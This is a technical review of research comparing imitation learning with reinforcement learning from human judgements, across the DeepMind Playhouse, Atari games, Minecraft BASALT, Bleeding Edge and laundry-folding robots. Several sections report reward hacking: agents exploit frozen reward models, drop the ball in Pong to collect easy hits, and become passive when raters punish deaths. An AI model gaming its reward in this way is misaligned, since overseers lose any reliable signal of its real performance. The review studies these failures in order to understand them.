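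The researchers compared BC and BC+RL on 162 scenarios drawn from sessions in which setters had tried to find requests the agent would struggle with. Roughly a quarter are questions. The instructions include "Build a tower with white objects in the living room" and "Touch the potted plant using the bird toy". Another is to eat two fruits, although the agent has no action for eating.

Each agent made 1,620 attempts, ten at each scenario. If the attempts were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. But attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. In the extreme case where all ten always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 3.9 points.

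Abramson and colleagues report that BC+RL scored significantly higher than BC. It also outscored a cloned agent with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), though it had only 71 million.

Good evidence suggests that this kind of test tracks live performance. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the ranking of agents by scenario score correlated at 0.81 with their ranking in live sessions, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for how well agents predicted human actions. Raters were nearly 90% accurate on reference episodes, averaging their accuracy on successes and failures. The agents in that study were variants of the imitation agent, so the correlation might differ for agents trained on a learned reward.

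The test shares a weakness with training by replay, which is that the setter doesn't respond to the agent. The setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so a scenario can't test whether the agent follows up on an answer or hands an object to a moving person. The test therefore doesn't penalise an agent that practised with an unresponsive setter for being poor at conversation.

### Live sessions

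In the third test, people acted as setters for the agents in real time. They gave an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. BC+RL succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues describe this as 93% of the human rate, but the figure is 92% elsewhere in the paper and in DeepMind's summary.

Either percentage implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time, and so failed in 3% or 4% of interactions. The agent failed in 11%, roughly three times as often.

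BC+RL did significantly better than BC in these sessions too. In the 2021 study, a slightly smaller cloned agent of the same design succeeded just over 70% of the time, or 75% of the human rate. Comparing that result with BC+RL's gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the two come from separate evaluations.

Live scores also depend on what setters ask for. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters give somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents. This would make BC look better than it is and understate its gap to BC+RL. It could also make BC+RL look better relative to people than it is, if setters gave human solvers harder instructions.

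"Human level" is a loose standard. People scored about 73% on average on DeepMind's first set of scenarios, while experts could get close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human failures and found that in 25 the player had not attempted the task. Another 41 were due to rater mistakes, strict standards or ambiguous answers. An agent can therefore match the average human score partly by attempting every task.

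### Speed, size and questions

BC+RL also completed tasks sooner, both in the scenarios and in live sessions. Abramson and colleagues show this by plotting the cumulative share of successes against time. Such a curve also rises faster for an agent that succeeds more often, so it doesn't cleanly separate speed from success rate. But a gain in speed would be unsurprising, because cloning copies the pauses of human players, while a discounted reward favours finishing quickly.

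To test the effect of size, the researchers trained networks with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. BC+RL beat BC at every size and kept improving as the networks grew. The researchers enlarged the reward model together with the agent, so the results don't show whether the larger agents acted better because of their own capacity or because they had a better reward model.

The gains were larger for instructions than for questions, perhaps partly because of the weights in the training loss. For movement, cloning has twice the weight of the reward, but for language it has fifty times the weight. The losses have different scales, so these ratios don't directly measure influence, but they suggest that the reward had less influence on what the agent said than on how it moved.

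Answering questions may also leave less room for improvement, because short answers give errors little time to accumulate and guessing works better than it does for instructions. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, an agent without vision still did reasonably well on questions but failed almost completely at following instructions.

### Two revealing comparisons

Two further agents help explain where the improvement came from. One practised on the six scripted tasks, with the programs' output as its reward. The other practised with replayed setters but used the autoregressive reward model, which predicts the raters' marks directly.

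| Agent | Practice | Source of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | none | none | baseline |
| Scripted reward | six scripted tasks | programs | good on scripted tasks, poor on the 162 scenarios |
| Autoregressive | replayed setters | predicted marks | better than BC, worse than IBT |
| IBT | replayed setters | change in utility | better than BC on every test |

The agent with scripted rewards shows that practice in the house isn't enough by itself. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the agent could not generalise to the variety of human requests. But unlike the IBT agent, it got its reward from programs and its instructions from six templates, and the result can't show which difference mattered more. An agent that practised on thousands of varied requests with some other reward might have done much better.

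The comparison with the autoregressive reward model is better controlled, because both reward models learned from the same marks, started from the same cloned network and used the same artificial failures. Both agents then practised with replayed setters. IBT's advantage on the "Position" task and the 162 scenarios is therefore good evidence that the way researchers turn marks into a reward matters.

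Differences in reward size could explain part of the gap between the autoregressive model and IBT. The autoregressive model gives rewards of 1, −1 or 0, while IBT's reward is the change in utility it has learned. With fixed weights in the training loss, larger rewards pull the agent further from imitation. Abramson and colleagues list one set of weights and describe the autoregressive experiments as preliminary, so better tuning of the autoregressive version might have narrowed the gap.

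### Would more imitation have done as well?

The study did not train an agent on extra demonstrations that took as much human effort as the new sessions and marks. The cloned agent's training set in the 2021 study had 275,676 episodes, while raters marked 364,690. Some of the marked episodes were existing recordings of two people, so not all of them had to be newly recorded. Even so, the budget for new sessions and marks could have paid for many more demonstrations.

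Those demonstrations would probably have helped. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* compared cloned agents trained on amounts ranging from one sixteenth of the data to all of it, and people judged the agents trained on more data to be better. The plateau on "Position" shows that longer training on the existing recordings had stopped helping, which doesn't rule out a benefit from new recordings.

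The co-pilot sessions would have made particularly useful demonstrations because they show a person recovering from a situation the agent had got into, which ordinary recordings do not. However, BC+RL's cloning loss used only recordings of two people, and the study includes no agent that cloned the co-pilots' corrections.

Practice may also account for part of the gain. In the earlier version of the house, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* trained a network to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and rewarded the agent for behaviour the network classified as human. Raters judged the cloned agent successful in 37% of episodes. Practice with this reward raised the figure to 47%, or to 57% when half the practice episodes replayed human setters. The reward came from demonstrations alone, without any marks. Including a similar agent in the 2022 study would have helped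 separate the value of the marks from that of practice.

The study also has no agent that cloned only approved behaviour. Discarding whole episodes that people judged as failures might have changed little, because raters in the earlier house passed 93% of the human solvers' instruction-following episodes. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), which also trained success detectors on Playhouse verdicts, tested this kind of filtering on a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert and remove gears by imitating demonstrations that a detector had classified as successful. It succeeded in 55% to 75% of 20 trials, depending on the task. The experiment compared two detectors and did not include reinforcement learning.

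Marks within an episode allow finer selection, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, showed with a two-armed robot that folds towels. People labelled stretches of its recordings as progressing, regressing or stagnant, much like the positive marks, negative marks and unmarked spans in the Playhouse. A model learned these labels and estimated the progress ΔG over each short sequence of actions. Each sequence then received a weight in the cloning loss:

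$$w = \frac{\Delta G - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

Here μ is the average progress in the batch and σ is its standard deviation. A sequence with average progress has a weight of 0.5, and one at least two standard deviations below average has a weight of 0. The policy therefore learns most from the productive parts of a recording, and does no trial and error of its own.

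Mao and colleagues used 972 episodes (20 hours of recordings), 163 of which contained corrections. The robot had to take one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box within two minutes. It succeeded 99.4% of the time. This task is far narrower than the Playhouse, but the result shows that progress labels can be very useful without reinforcement learning. Weighted cloning would have been an especially informative comparison in the Playhouse, because human solvers there spent much of their time idle.

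The Playhouse results support the combination of marks, reward model and practice over cloning the original recordings. They don't establish that marks were the best use of the extra human time. Other researchers would have difficulty testing this directly, because DeepMind had not released the environment, data or annotation tools when it published its evaluation method.

### Short-sighted marks

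Abramson and colleagues worry that raters' focus on short-term events may produce short-sighted agents. They add that training treats every mark as equally important.

The rating instructions could make the problem worse. An agent that doesn't know where the orange duck is may have to look in several rooms. Yet the instructions give wandering into a room other than the bedroom as an example of a negative event. A thoughtful rater might recognise a sensible search, but one who followed the example literally would penalise it.

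The discount factor makes the agent depend heavily on these intermediate judgements. The 2021 agent received 3.75 observations a second. If the factor of 0.96 applies once per observation, a reward about 4.5 seconds away counts for half its value. A reward 28 seconds away, the average time people in the earlier house needed for an instruction, counts for 1.4%. At the start of such a task, the reward for the final placing of the duck would therefore have little effect on the agent, which would rely on the reward for picking it up and entering the right room.

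The tests do little to expose this weakness, because most of the 162 scenarios require one action or one answer, and only a few require two actions in sequence. A better test would make the agent accept an apparent setback. Abramson and colleagues suggest collecting judgements over longer interactions, but note that the agent would then receive feedback less often.

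## Comparisons with imitation in games and driving simulators

Several smaller studies have compared imitation with a learned reward in a racing game, Atari games, a console game and Minecraft. The learned reward usually performed better than imitation in experiments designed around it. In an open Minecraft competition, however, entries that used a learned reward did no better than a basic agent trained by behavioural cloning.

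### Keeping to one lane

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, trained a network to steer a car in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game. The network's only input was the screen image, and training ran no faster than the game. A separate controller held the car at 50 km/h on a road without traffic, so the network only had to choose between left, right and no steering.

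For the imitation phase, a person drove for two hours, avoiding accidents but ignoring the lane markings. This gave about 70,000 images paired with key presses. The researchers then changed the goal to staying in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road. An instructor labelled about 30,000 images, roughly an hour of driving, as good if the car was in that lane and bad if it wasn't. The instructor gave the labels live and found two options easier than a graded scale. A reward network trained on these labels matched 97% of the held-out ones, and the agent then practised with it for about four days.

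On the network's scale from −1 to 1, the cloned policy's average reward was −0.45. If nearly all the scores were close to −1 or 1, the car was in the correct lane a little over a quarter of the time, about what one would expect from a driver who ignores lanes. The retrained agent scored higher, but the cloned policy had not been trained on the new task. In *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, a later version of the paper, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) admit that the comparison is not exactly "apples to apples". A fairer comparison would have used a policy cloned from an hour of driving in the correct lane.

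The average reward is also a weak measure, because it comes from the same network that trained the agent. The only independent measure was a count of accidents, based on sudden drops in speed. At the start of practice, an agent with random weights had about 117 accidents every 25 minutes, and one that started from the cloned policy had 67. This advantage later disappeared, with averages of 41 and 44.5. A second network, trained to recognise dangerous situations, helped for longer by handing control to the cloned policy whenever the car was in danger. This reduced the accidents to 47 at the start and 23 later.

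When the reward network was trained on only a fifth of the labels, its accuracy fell to 66%. An agent trained with it drove worse when scored with the network trained on all the labels.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compared imitation alone with a fuller method that had the same goal. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, or 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The imitation baseline learned only from these recordings. The full method started with the same imitation, then alternated between practice and pairwise choices between 1.7-second clips. It used 1,133 to 6,800 choices per game and 50 million steps of practice, equivalent to about 39 days of play at normal speed.

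In most runs, a program made the choices by picking the clip with more points, and the agent never saw the score. According to the paper's results section, combining demonstrations with these choices beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, though the abstract gives the figure as seven games out of nine. About 1,000 choices were enough to beat imitation in seven games.

The baseline had no practice and far less human input. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 choices would take a person about nine hours. Agents that learned from choices did about as well with half the demonstrations as with all of them, so extra demonstrations might not have helped much, but this result doesn't show how much they would have helped an agent that only imitates.

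The paper's appendices also allow a comparison with the tester. The learned-reward agent in this table also had automatic labels that ranked the tester's clips above clips of the agent's early play. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm with the real game score as its reward.

| Game | Tester's average | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
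| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent outscored the tester in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the three games the tester played poorly. The demonstrations lowered its score in Enduro, where an agent trained on choices alone scored 1,600. In Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent scored far below the tester even when trained on the real score, so the learned reward was not the main obstacle. In Seaquest, however, the agent never learned to surface its submarine, partly because the choices didn't capture how much more some events were worth than others.

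In Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of short clips contained none, and the program rated the two clips equal. Training on the reward learned from these choices seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. The automatic labels repaired much of the damage because they gave the reward model some examples of good play.

In a smaller set of runs, human contractors made the choices. The results were similar to those from the program's choices in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also judged play by things other than the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In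 Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive.

### A frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run with simulated choices, stopped updating it and trained another agent on it from scratch. Although this agent had the finished model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward models were still being updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed.

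The new agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. During the original training, such a loophole would have appeared in the clips once the agent used it often, and the next round of choices would have lowered the reward for it. The frozen model could not be corrected this way. Human error cannot explain the failure, because the program chose according to the game score.

A well-behaved agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is sound, because the model may be accurate only for the behaviour that this agent went through. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during normal training, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also froze their reward network before practice, apparently without the same problem. Their task was easier, since a single image usually shows which lane a car is in.

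### Three exits in Bleeding Edge

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used much more human play. Its agent had first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge, an online game for two teams of four. At the start of each match, players run for about ten seconds from one of four starting points to one of three pads, which launch them onto the main island. Human players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always took a particular one.

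The cloned agent reached an exit in only 56% of 1,000 attempts. One likely reason is that its training data covered thirteen characters and whole matches, while the test used one character and started without preceding play. Fine-tuning the agent on 300 successful human runs with that character, 100 for each exit, raised its success rate to 89%. A network trained on those 300 runs alone failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the fine-tuned agent, and was worse at recovering when it strayed from the usual routes.

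In this experiment, a program, not a person, ranked the episodes. It placed the desired exit above the other two, any exit above none, and faster runs above slower ones. About 100 of these synthetic comparisons were enough to train a reward model that ranked over 90% of test pairs correctly. The researchers estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour. However, a person would make some mistakes, and most preferences about style are harder to judge than which exit an agent took.

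Jelley and colleagues built their reward model on the agent's own network, as in the Playhouse. Versions that used random features of the images did worse at every number of comparisons. In Atari, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues had found that copying weights from the policy to the reward model made training unstable. A likely reason for the difference is that Jelley and colleagues had a far better network to copy, since theirs had learned from more than a year of play.

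The agent then practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, and received one reward at the end of each. It learned to take the left-hand exit consistently, but training towards the right-hand exit stalled near 40%, although the two tasks look equally hard. In recordings of the fine-tuned agent, only 1% of the runs that reached the right-hand exit began at the starting points on the right. Training stalled because half of all episodes began at those points, and in them the agent almost never produced the behaviour that the reward model was meant to reinforce.

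Fine-tuning on the 300 human runs had contributed to the problem by making the agent's behaviour less varied. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the agent learned the left and right exits more evenly but succeeded less often. They got better results by adding a step before practice in which the agent imitated the 20% of its recorded episodes that the reward model scored highest. With this step and the same amount of practice, the agent learned to take the right-hand exit reliably.

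The 300 human runs already included 100 to the right-hand exit, so cloning those would have been an easy alternative to the reward model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to make practice work than about whether this task needed practice.

### Minecraft with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four Minecraft tasks that had no programmed reward: find a cave, build and photograph a waterfall, pen up a pair of animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. Teams could choose their own methods. Human judges watched videos of two entries attempting the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system similar to the one used in chess turned their choices into scores.

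*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winner of the first contest, a team called KAIROS, as a hybrid. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) gives the team's own account. The team trained a policy for moving around by behavioural cloning, and people labelled 81,888 images with what was in view, such as a cave, animals or a good view of a waterfall. A hand-written program used a classifier trained on these labels to decide when to move on to the next step, and most of the other steps were scripts. KAIROS therefore relied heavily on simple human labels, but used them to trigger scripts rather than as a reward.

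The team chose this design because of the contest's limits. Each task came with only 40 to 80 demonstrations, some of them unsuccessful, too few for good cloning. Training for all four tasks could take at most four days in total, too short for reinforcement learning from images. The scripts helped mainly on the waterfall task, where KAIROS scored 2.81. It averaged about −0.05 on the other three tasks, compared with 0.74 for the runner-up.

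That runner-up, Obsidian, used only imitation, though its method also let the agent practise in the game. Its network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall instead of wandering off. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, followed Ibarz and colleagues and trained a reward model on comparisons between clips. The model predicted over 80% of the comparisons correctly, but the agent did not visibly improve when it practised with the model, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation alone.

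NotYourRL had run out of time to collect human choices, so it generated them using rules that ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A network can satisfy most of these rules by recognising fluent play, without learning anything about caves or houses. The result is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures, but it doesn't test human judgement.

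The 2022 contest came closer to such a comparison. Entrants could start from VPT, a large OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos, and could again use up to ten hours of human feedback. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report the scores in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, based on 3,049 judgements by 65 people. A score of zero is roughly average.

| Entry | Method | Score |
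|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | scripts, image detectors and a cloned policy for movement | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | imitation and a reward learned from pairwise choices | −0.36 |
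| KABasalt | imitation, then a reward learned from preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | none | −1.35 |

The winner, GoUp, was again a hybrid. It built houses from fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and used learned components to find suitable places and animals. KAIROS, which had won earlier with a hybrid, switched to a learned reward and finished level with the cloning baseline. The organisers gave KAIROS and KABasalt research prizes because their entries were closer to what the contest was meant to encourage.

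The scripts won because the people who wrote them already knew the steps. Someone who knows how to build a wall in Minecraft can script it in an afternoon, while an agent would have to discover it through practice. But the scripts would be useless for a fifth task. The contest's rules also made learned rewards hard to use, though probably not because they limited feedback. At the labelling speed in the Atari study, ten hours would give about 1,900 choices per task, and about 1,000 were enough to beat imitation in seven of the Atari games. Practice was probably the tighter limit, with four days on a single older graphics processor for all four tasks. KABasalt also had to make incompatible software work together. The low scores therefore show that learned rewards were hard to get working with little time and computing power, but not how well they could do with more.

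### Cloning only what people approve

A simpler option, between plain imitation and reinforcement learning, is to train the policy to copy only the episodes that people judged successful. These episodes can come from human players or from the agent itself. Jelley and colleagues used both, first the 300 successful human runs and then the top-scored 20% of the agent's own episodes.

When the episodes come from the agent, this is close to reinforcement learning. If an episode τ earns a reward R of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the basic policy-gradient method changes the policy π in the direction:

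$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \ln \pi(\tau)\right]$$

Here ln π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions in the episode. Failed episodes contribute nothing, and passed ones make their own actions more likely, as cloning them would. Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning collects new episodes after each update, so it can build on what the agent has just learned. Most versions also subtract an average reward, so that failed episodes make their actions less likely.

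Cloning approved episodes is easier to run than optimising a policy against a reward model. It is also harder to exploit, because the policy copies existing behaviour and so can't search for errors in the reward model. If a model selects the episodes, it may still accept a few bad ones that it scores too highly.

The method can only select from what the episodes contain. An agent that takes the right-hand exit 30% of the time provides plenty of examples, but one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts provides almost none. The selection also favours easy cases. If an agent passes 90 of 100 easy instructions and 10 of 100 hard ones, the approved set contains 90 easy episodes and only 10 hard ones, so the agent gets few examples of the instructions it most needs to improve on. Selecting the best attempts at each instruction separately would keep easy and hard instructions balanced.

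Filtering also does little when nearly everything passes, as in the Playhouse recordings of human players. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published 13,928 videos of people doing the BASALT tasks and counted 95% of the demonstrations as successes. But a success only meant that the player had ended the episode deliberately, instead of dying or running out of time. Discarding the other 5% would still leave in ugly houses whose builders had ended the episode deliberately, so a useful filter would need people to judge the houses.

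### When judgements are worth collecting

Imitation is often enough when the demonstrators are good at the task and do what the developer wants. Cloned policies handled movement well enough for both winning BASALT entries, and in Bleeding Edge, imitating 300 well-chosen runs removed three quarters of the failures without a reward model. Better demonstrations are worth trying first, because imitation requires no practice and avoids the risk of reward hacking.

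Judgements are more useful when the demonstrations are of mixed quality. The Atari agent outperformed its demonstrator only in games the demonstrator played badly. People may also dislike seeing their own habits copied. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that people don't want self-driving cars to drive as aggressively as they do.

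Awkward controls can spoil demonstrations too. In the same study, 15 people used a keyboard to steer a robot arm and teach it to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. One system inferred a reward from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 preference questions. Participants thought the robot trained with preference questions did the task better, and several complained that the arm was hard to steer. The robot trained only on demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the target, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. Neither system cloned actions, so this is evidence about the two kinds of human input, not about cloning itself.

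A demonstration can greatly reduce the number of questions the judge must answer. In a simple driving simulator with a simulated judge, Palan and colleagues found that ten questions after one demonstration worked as well as 30 questions without one. With a simulated robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because they were of poor quality.

Judgements also work well when the agent already does the right thing some of the time, as it did with the left-hand exit in Bleeding Edge. However, an average success rate can be misleading. The agent reached the right-hand exit fairly often overall, but hardly ever from half of its starting points. Developers should therefore check success rates for each kind of situation before paying for labels.

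The usual argument for judgements is that some goals are easier to recognise than to achieve. Lane-keeping is one example, at least for an instructor steering with a keyboard. Building a village house in Minecraft is a better one, since anyone can see whether a house matches its neighbours, but experienced players took six and a half minutes on average to build one. Yet the learned rewards did not produce good builders. The judges in 2022 called 44% of the house comparisons a draw, which suggests that many pairs of attempts were about equally bad. Even if people can recognise a good house, an agent learns little from their choices until some of its attempts start to look like houses.

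## Repeated rounds with human judges

Many projects keep collecting judgements as the agent improves, for two reasons. If the agent is learning to build houses, judges can't approve of a good house until it has built one. Once it does, a reward model trained only on earlier judgements has to score behaviour unlike anything in its training data. There is good evidence that continued collection helps, but most of it doesn't separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of having more labels.

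### How labels go out of date

A reward model learns from human judgements of how an earlier version of the agent behaved. Suppose people have judged a cloned agent's attempts to build towers, and the agent rarely stacked more than two objects. From these judgements, the model learns that putting one object on another is good and dropping one is bad. Reinforcement learning might then produce an agent that stacks five objects, or one that leans a pile against a wall. The model would score both behaviours even though no rater has judged anything like them.

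Training also pushes the agent toward behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 ways of building that people would like equally well, and the model's score for each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The agent will settle on the method with the highest score, which will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 methods, it will be about 3.2 points too high. New labels on the agent's current behaviour correct this error, while extra labels on its old behaviour mostly correct scores that no longer matter.

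Human judgements of an agent are harder to reuse than labels in supervised learning. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2022 Playhouse study, notes that researchers can run many experiments on a set of photographs that people have labelled once. Judgements of an agent apply to only one or a few policies and become less useful when the policy changes. Each new judgement also provides less information as the agent's pass rate approaches 100%.

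### Asking throughout training

In the work of Christiano and colleagues, the agent practised with the current reward model while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on their answers, all at the same time rather than in separate rounds. People answered most often at the beginning. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. The rate of questions then fell to half its starting value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million.

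For Atari games, 500 comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, it no longer trained on the oldest 2,500.

The researchers trained agents on eight simulated-robot tasks, using 700 human choices per task. In other runs, a program with access to the true reward made 350, 700 or 1,400 choices instead. With 700 choices, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 from the program, they did slightly better, possibly because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

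Human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There they were better, apparently because people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. These comparisons are rough, because each task had only one run with human choices, and one of the researchers made the choices for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder. In Beamrider and Pong, an agent trained on 3,300 choices by the program matched or nearly matched one trained on the real score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert it came close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but did not reach the same level.

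Agents trained on 5,500 human choices per game usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of program choices, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human choices worked better than training on the real score. An agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it hardly ever scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

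The researchers also trained behaviour that the standard rewards were not designed to produce. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 choices, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Asking people throughout training was affordable at this scale. They estimated that the labels for one Atari game cost about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

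### All the questions at the start

To test whether the timing of comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained agents whose reward models learned only from comparisons made at the beginning. The program made all the comparisons, so human error could not affect the results. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons with either schedule. In Atari, the early schedule used 5,000 and the standard one 5,500, a difference too small to explain much.

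The agents with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements. The researchers attribute this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball most of the time, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and very few being won. The model could learn that losing a point is bad, but had few examples from which to learn that winning one is good.

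The Pong result is the best direct evidence for fresh labels, because the number of labels hardly changed. It agrees with the later Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which new agents exploited frozen reward models. But Pong is an extreme case, since the early labels described an agent that could barely play. A cloned agent already does much of what people want, so labels on its behaviour should stay useful for longer. The Pong result therefore shows that the timing of labels can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much timing matters after imitation.

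The human runs provide a smaller piece of evidence. One contractor departed from the planned labelling schedule for a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the robot's progress became irregular. The researchers also suspect that uneven labelling hurt some of the Atari agents because too many labels covered a narrow part of the game.

### Building towers in the Playhouse

The Playhouse agents were first trained by imitation. Abramson and colleagues tested repeated labelling on one kind of request, building a tower. Human setters received the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower" and made up their own versions, for example by naming the objects or the place.

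In the first round, the cloned agent took part in 55,000 episodes. People marked these episodes, and the researchers trained a reward model on the marks and used it to train a first BC+RL agent. In the second round, this agent took part in another 66,000 episodes, which people marked in the same way. The researchers then trained a second reward model on all 121,000 episodes and used it to train a second BC+RL agent. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, they add up to about 10,000 hours of play.

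Human raters then judged the agents on tower-building scenarios from held-out episodes. The first BC+RL agent scored higher than the cloned agent, and the second scored higher than both the first and the human players. As in the other Playhouse tests, though, the human score is only a rough benchmark.

In both rounds, the reward model and the agent restarted from the weights of the cloned agent. The second agent therefore had to progress from clumsy to skilled building with one fixed reward model, which had to score both clumsy and good attempts correctly. This is a strong reason to keep the old marks. Christiano and colleagues could drop old answers because their agent never restarted. The restart also makes the tower result better evidence about the reward model, because an agent that had carried on from the first round might have done well with a model that was accurate only for skilled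 building.

The experiment covers only one task and two rounds, so it can't show whether a third round would have helped or whether the gains would carry over to other requests. For question answering, the paper mentions only preliminary runs on a task called "Name objects". It links them to the smaller gains on questions elsewhere in the study, which suggests that the runs went less well.

Abramson and colleagues also do not report how accurate the reward model was in either round. It would have been especially useful to know how well the first model predicted marks on the first BC+RL agent's episodes, and how well the second model predicted the same kind of marks on episodes held out from its training. If the first model had predicted poorly and the second well, that would have shown directly that the old labels had gone out of date. The only evidence that the second reward model was better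 is that it produced a better agent.

### Robots that people pass or fail

Since 2025, researchers have run similar rounds on real robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes robots at the company Physical Intelligence that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, and people judge each attempt against several criteria, such as the quality of a fold and where the robot put the item. The researchers combine these judgements into a single pass or fail.

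The verdict determines the reward for each step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{last step of a passed episode} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{last step of a failed episode} \\ -1 & \text{any other step} \end{cases}$$

C_fail is a large constant, so a failure receives a much lower total reward than a slow success. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards. In an episode that is going well, this sum is minus the number of steps left. If the network predicts 4,000 steps left and, 50 steps later, predicts 3,900, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50. The advantage of its actions is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50. If the prediction had stayed at 4,000, the advantage would have been −50.

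The policy then trains to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, and receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" with each one. When the robot is working, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive". Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a web article on the project, says the labels are used because a robot that simply copied its own past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes. The method is closer to selective cloning than to the Playhouse training, so it should also be harder to exploit.

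For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the cut-off in each round so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive. "Positive" therefore means better than usual for that round, although the underlying human verdicts are absolute. In some tasks, an expert could also take over by remote control to correct the robot, and these corrections always counted as positive.

| Task | Rounds | New episodes per round | Result |
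|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 2 | 300, without corrections | success above 90% after the first round; 50% more successes per hour after both |
| Assembling boxes | 2 | 600 without corrections, 360 with | successes per hour fell, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar up | 2 | 600 | 97% success |
| Making espresso | 1 | 414 without corrections, 429 with | successes per hour more than doubled; failures about halved |

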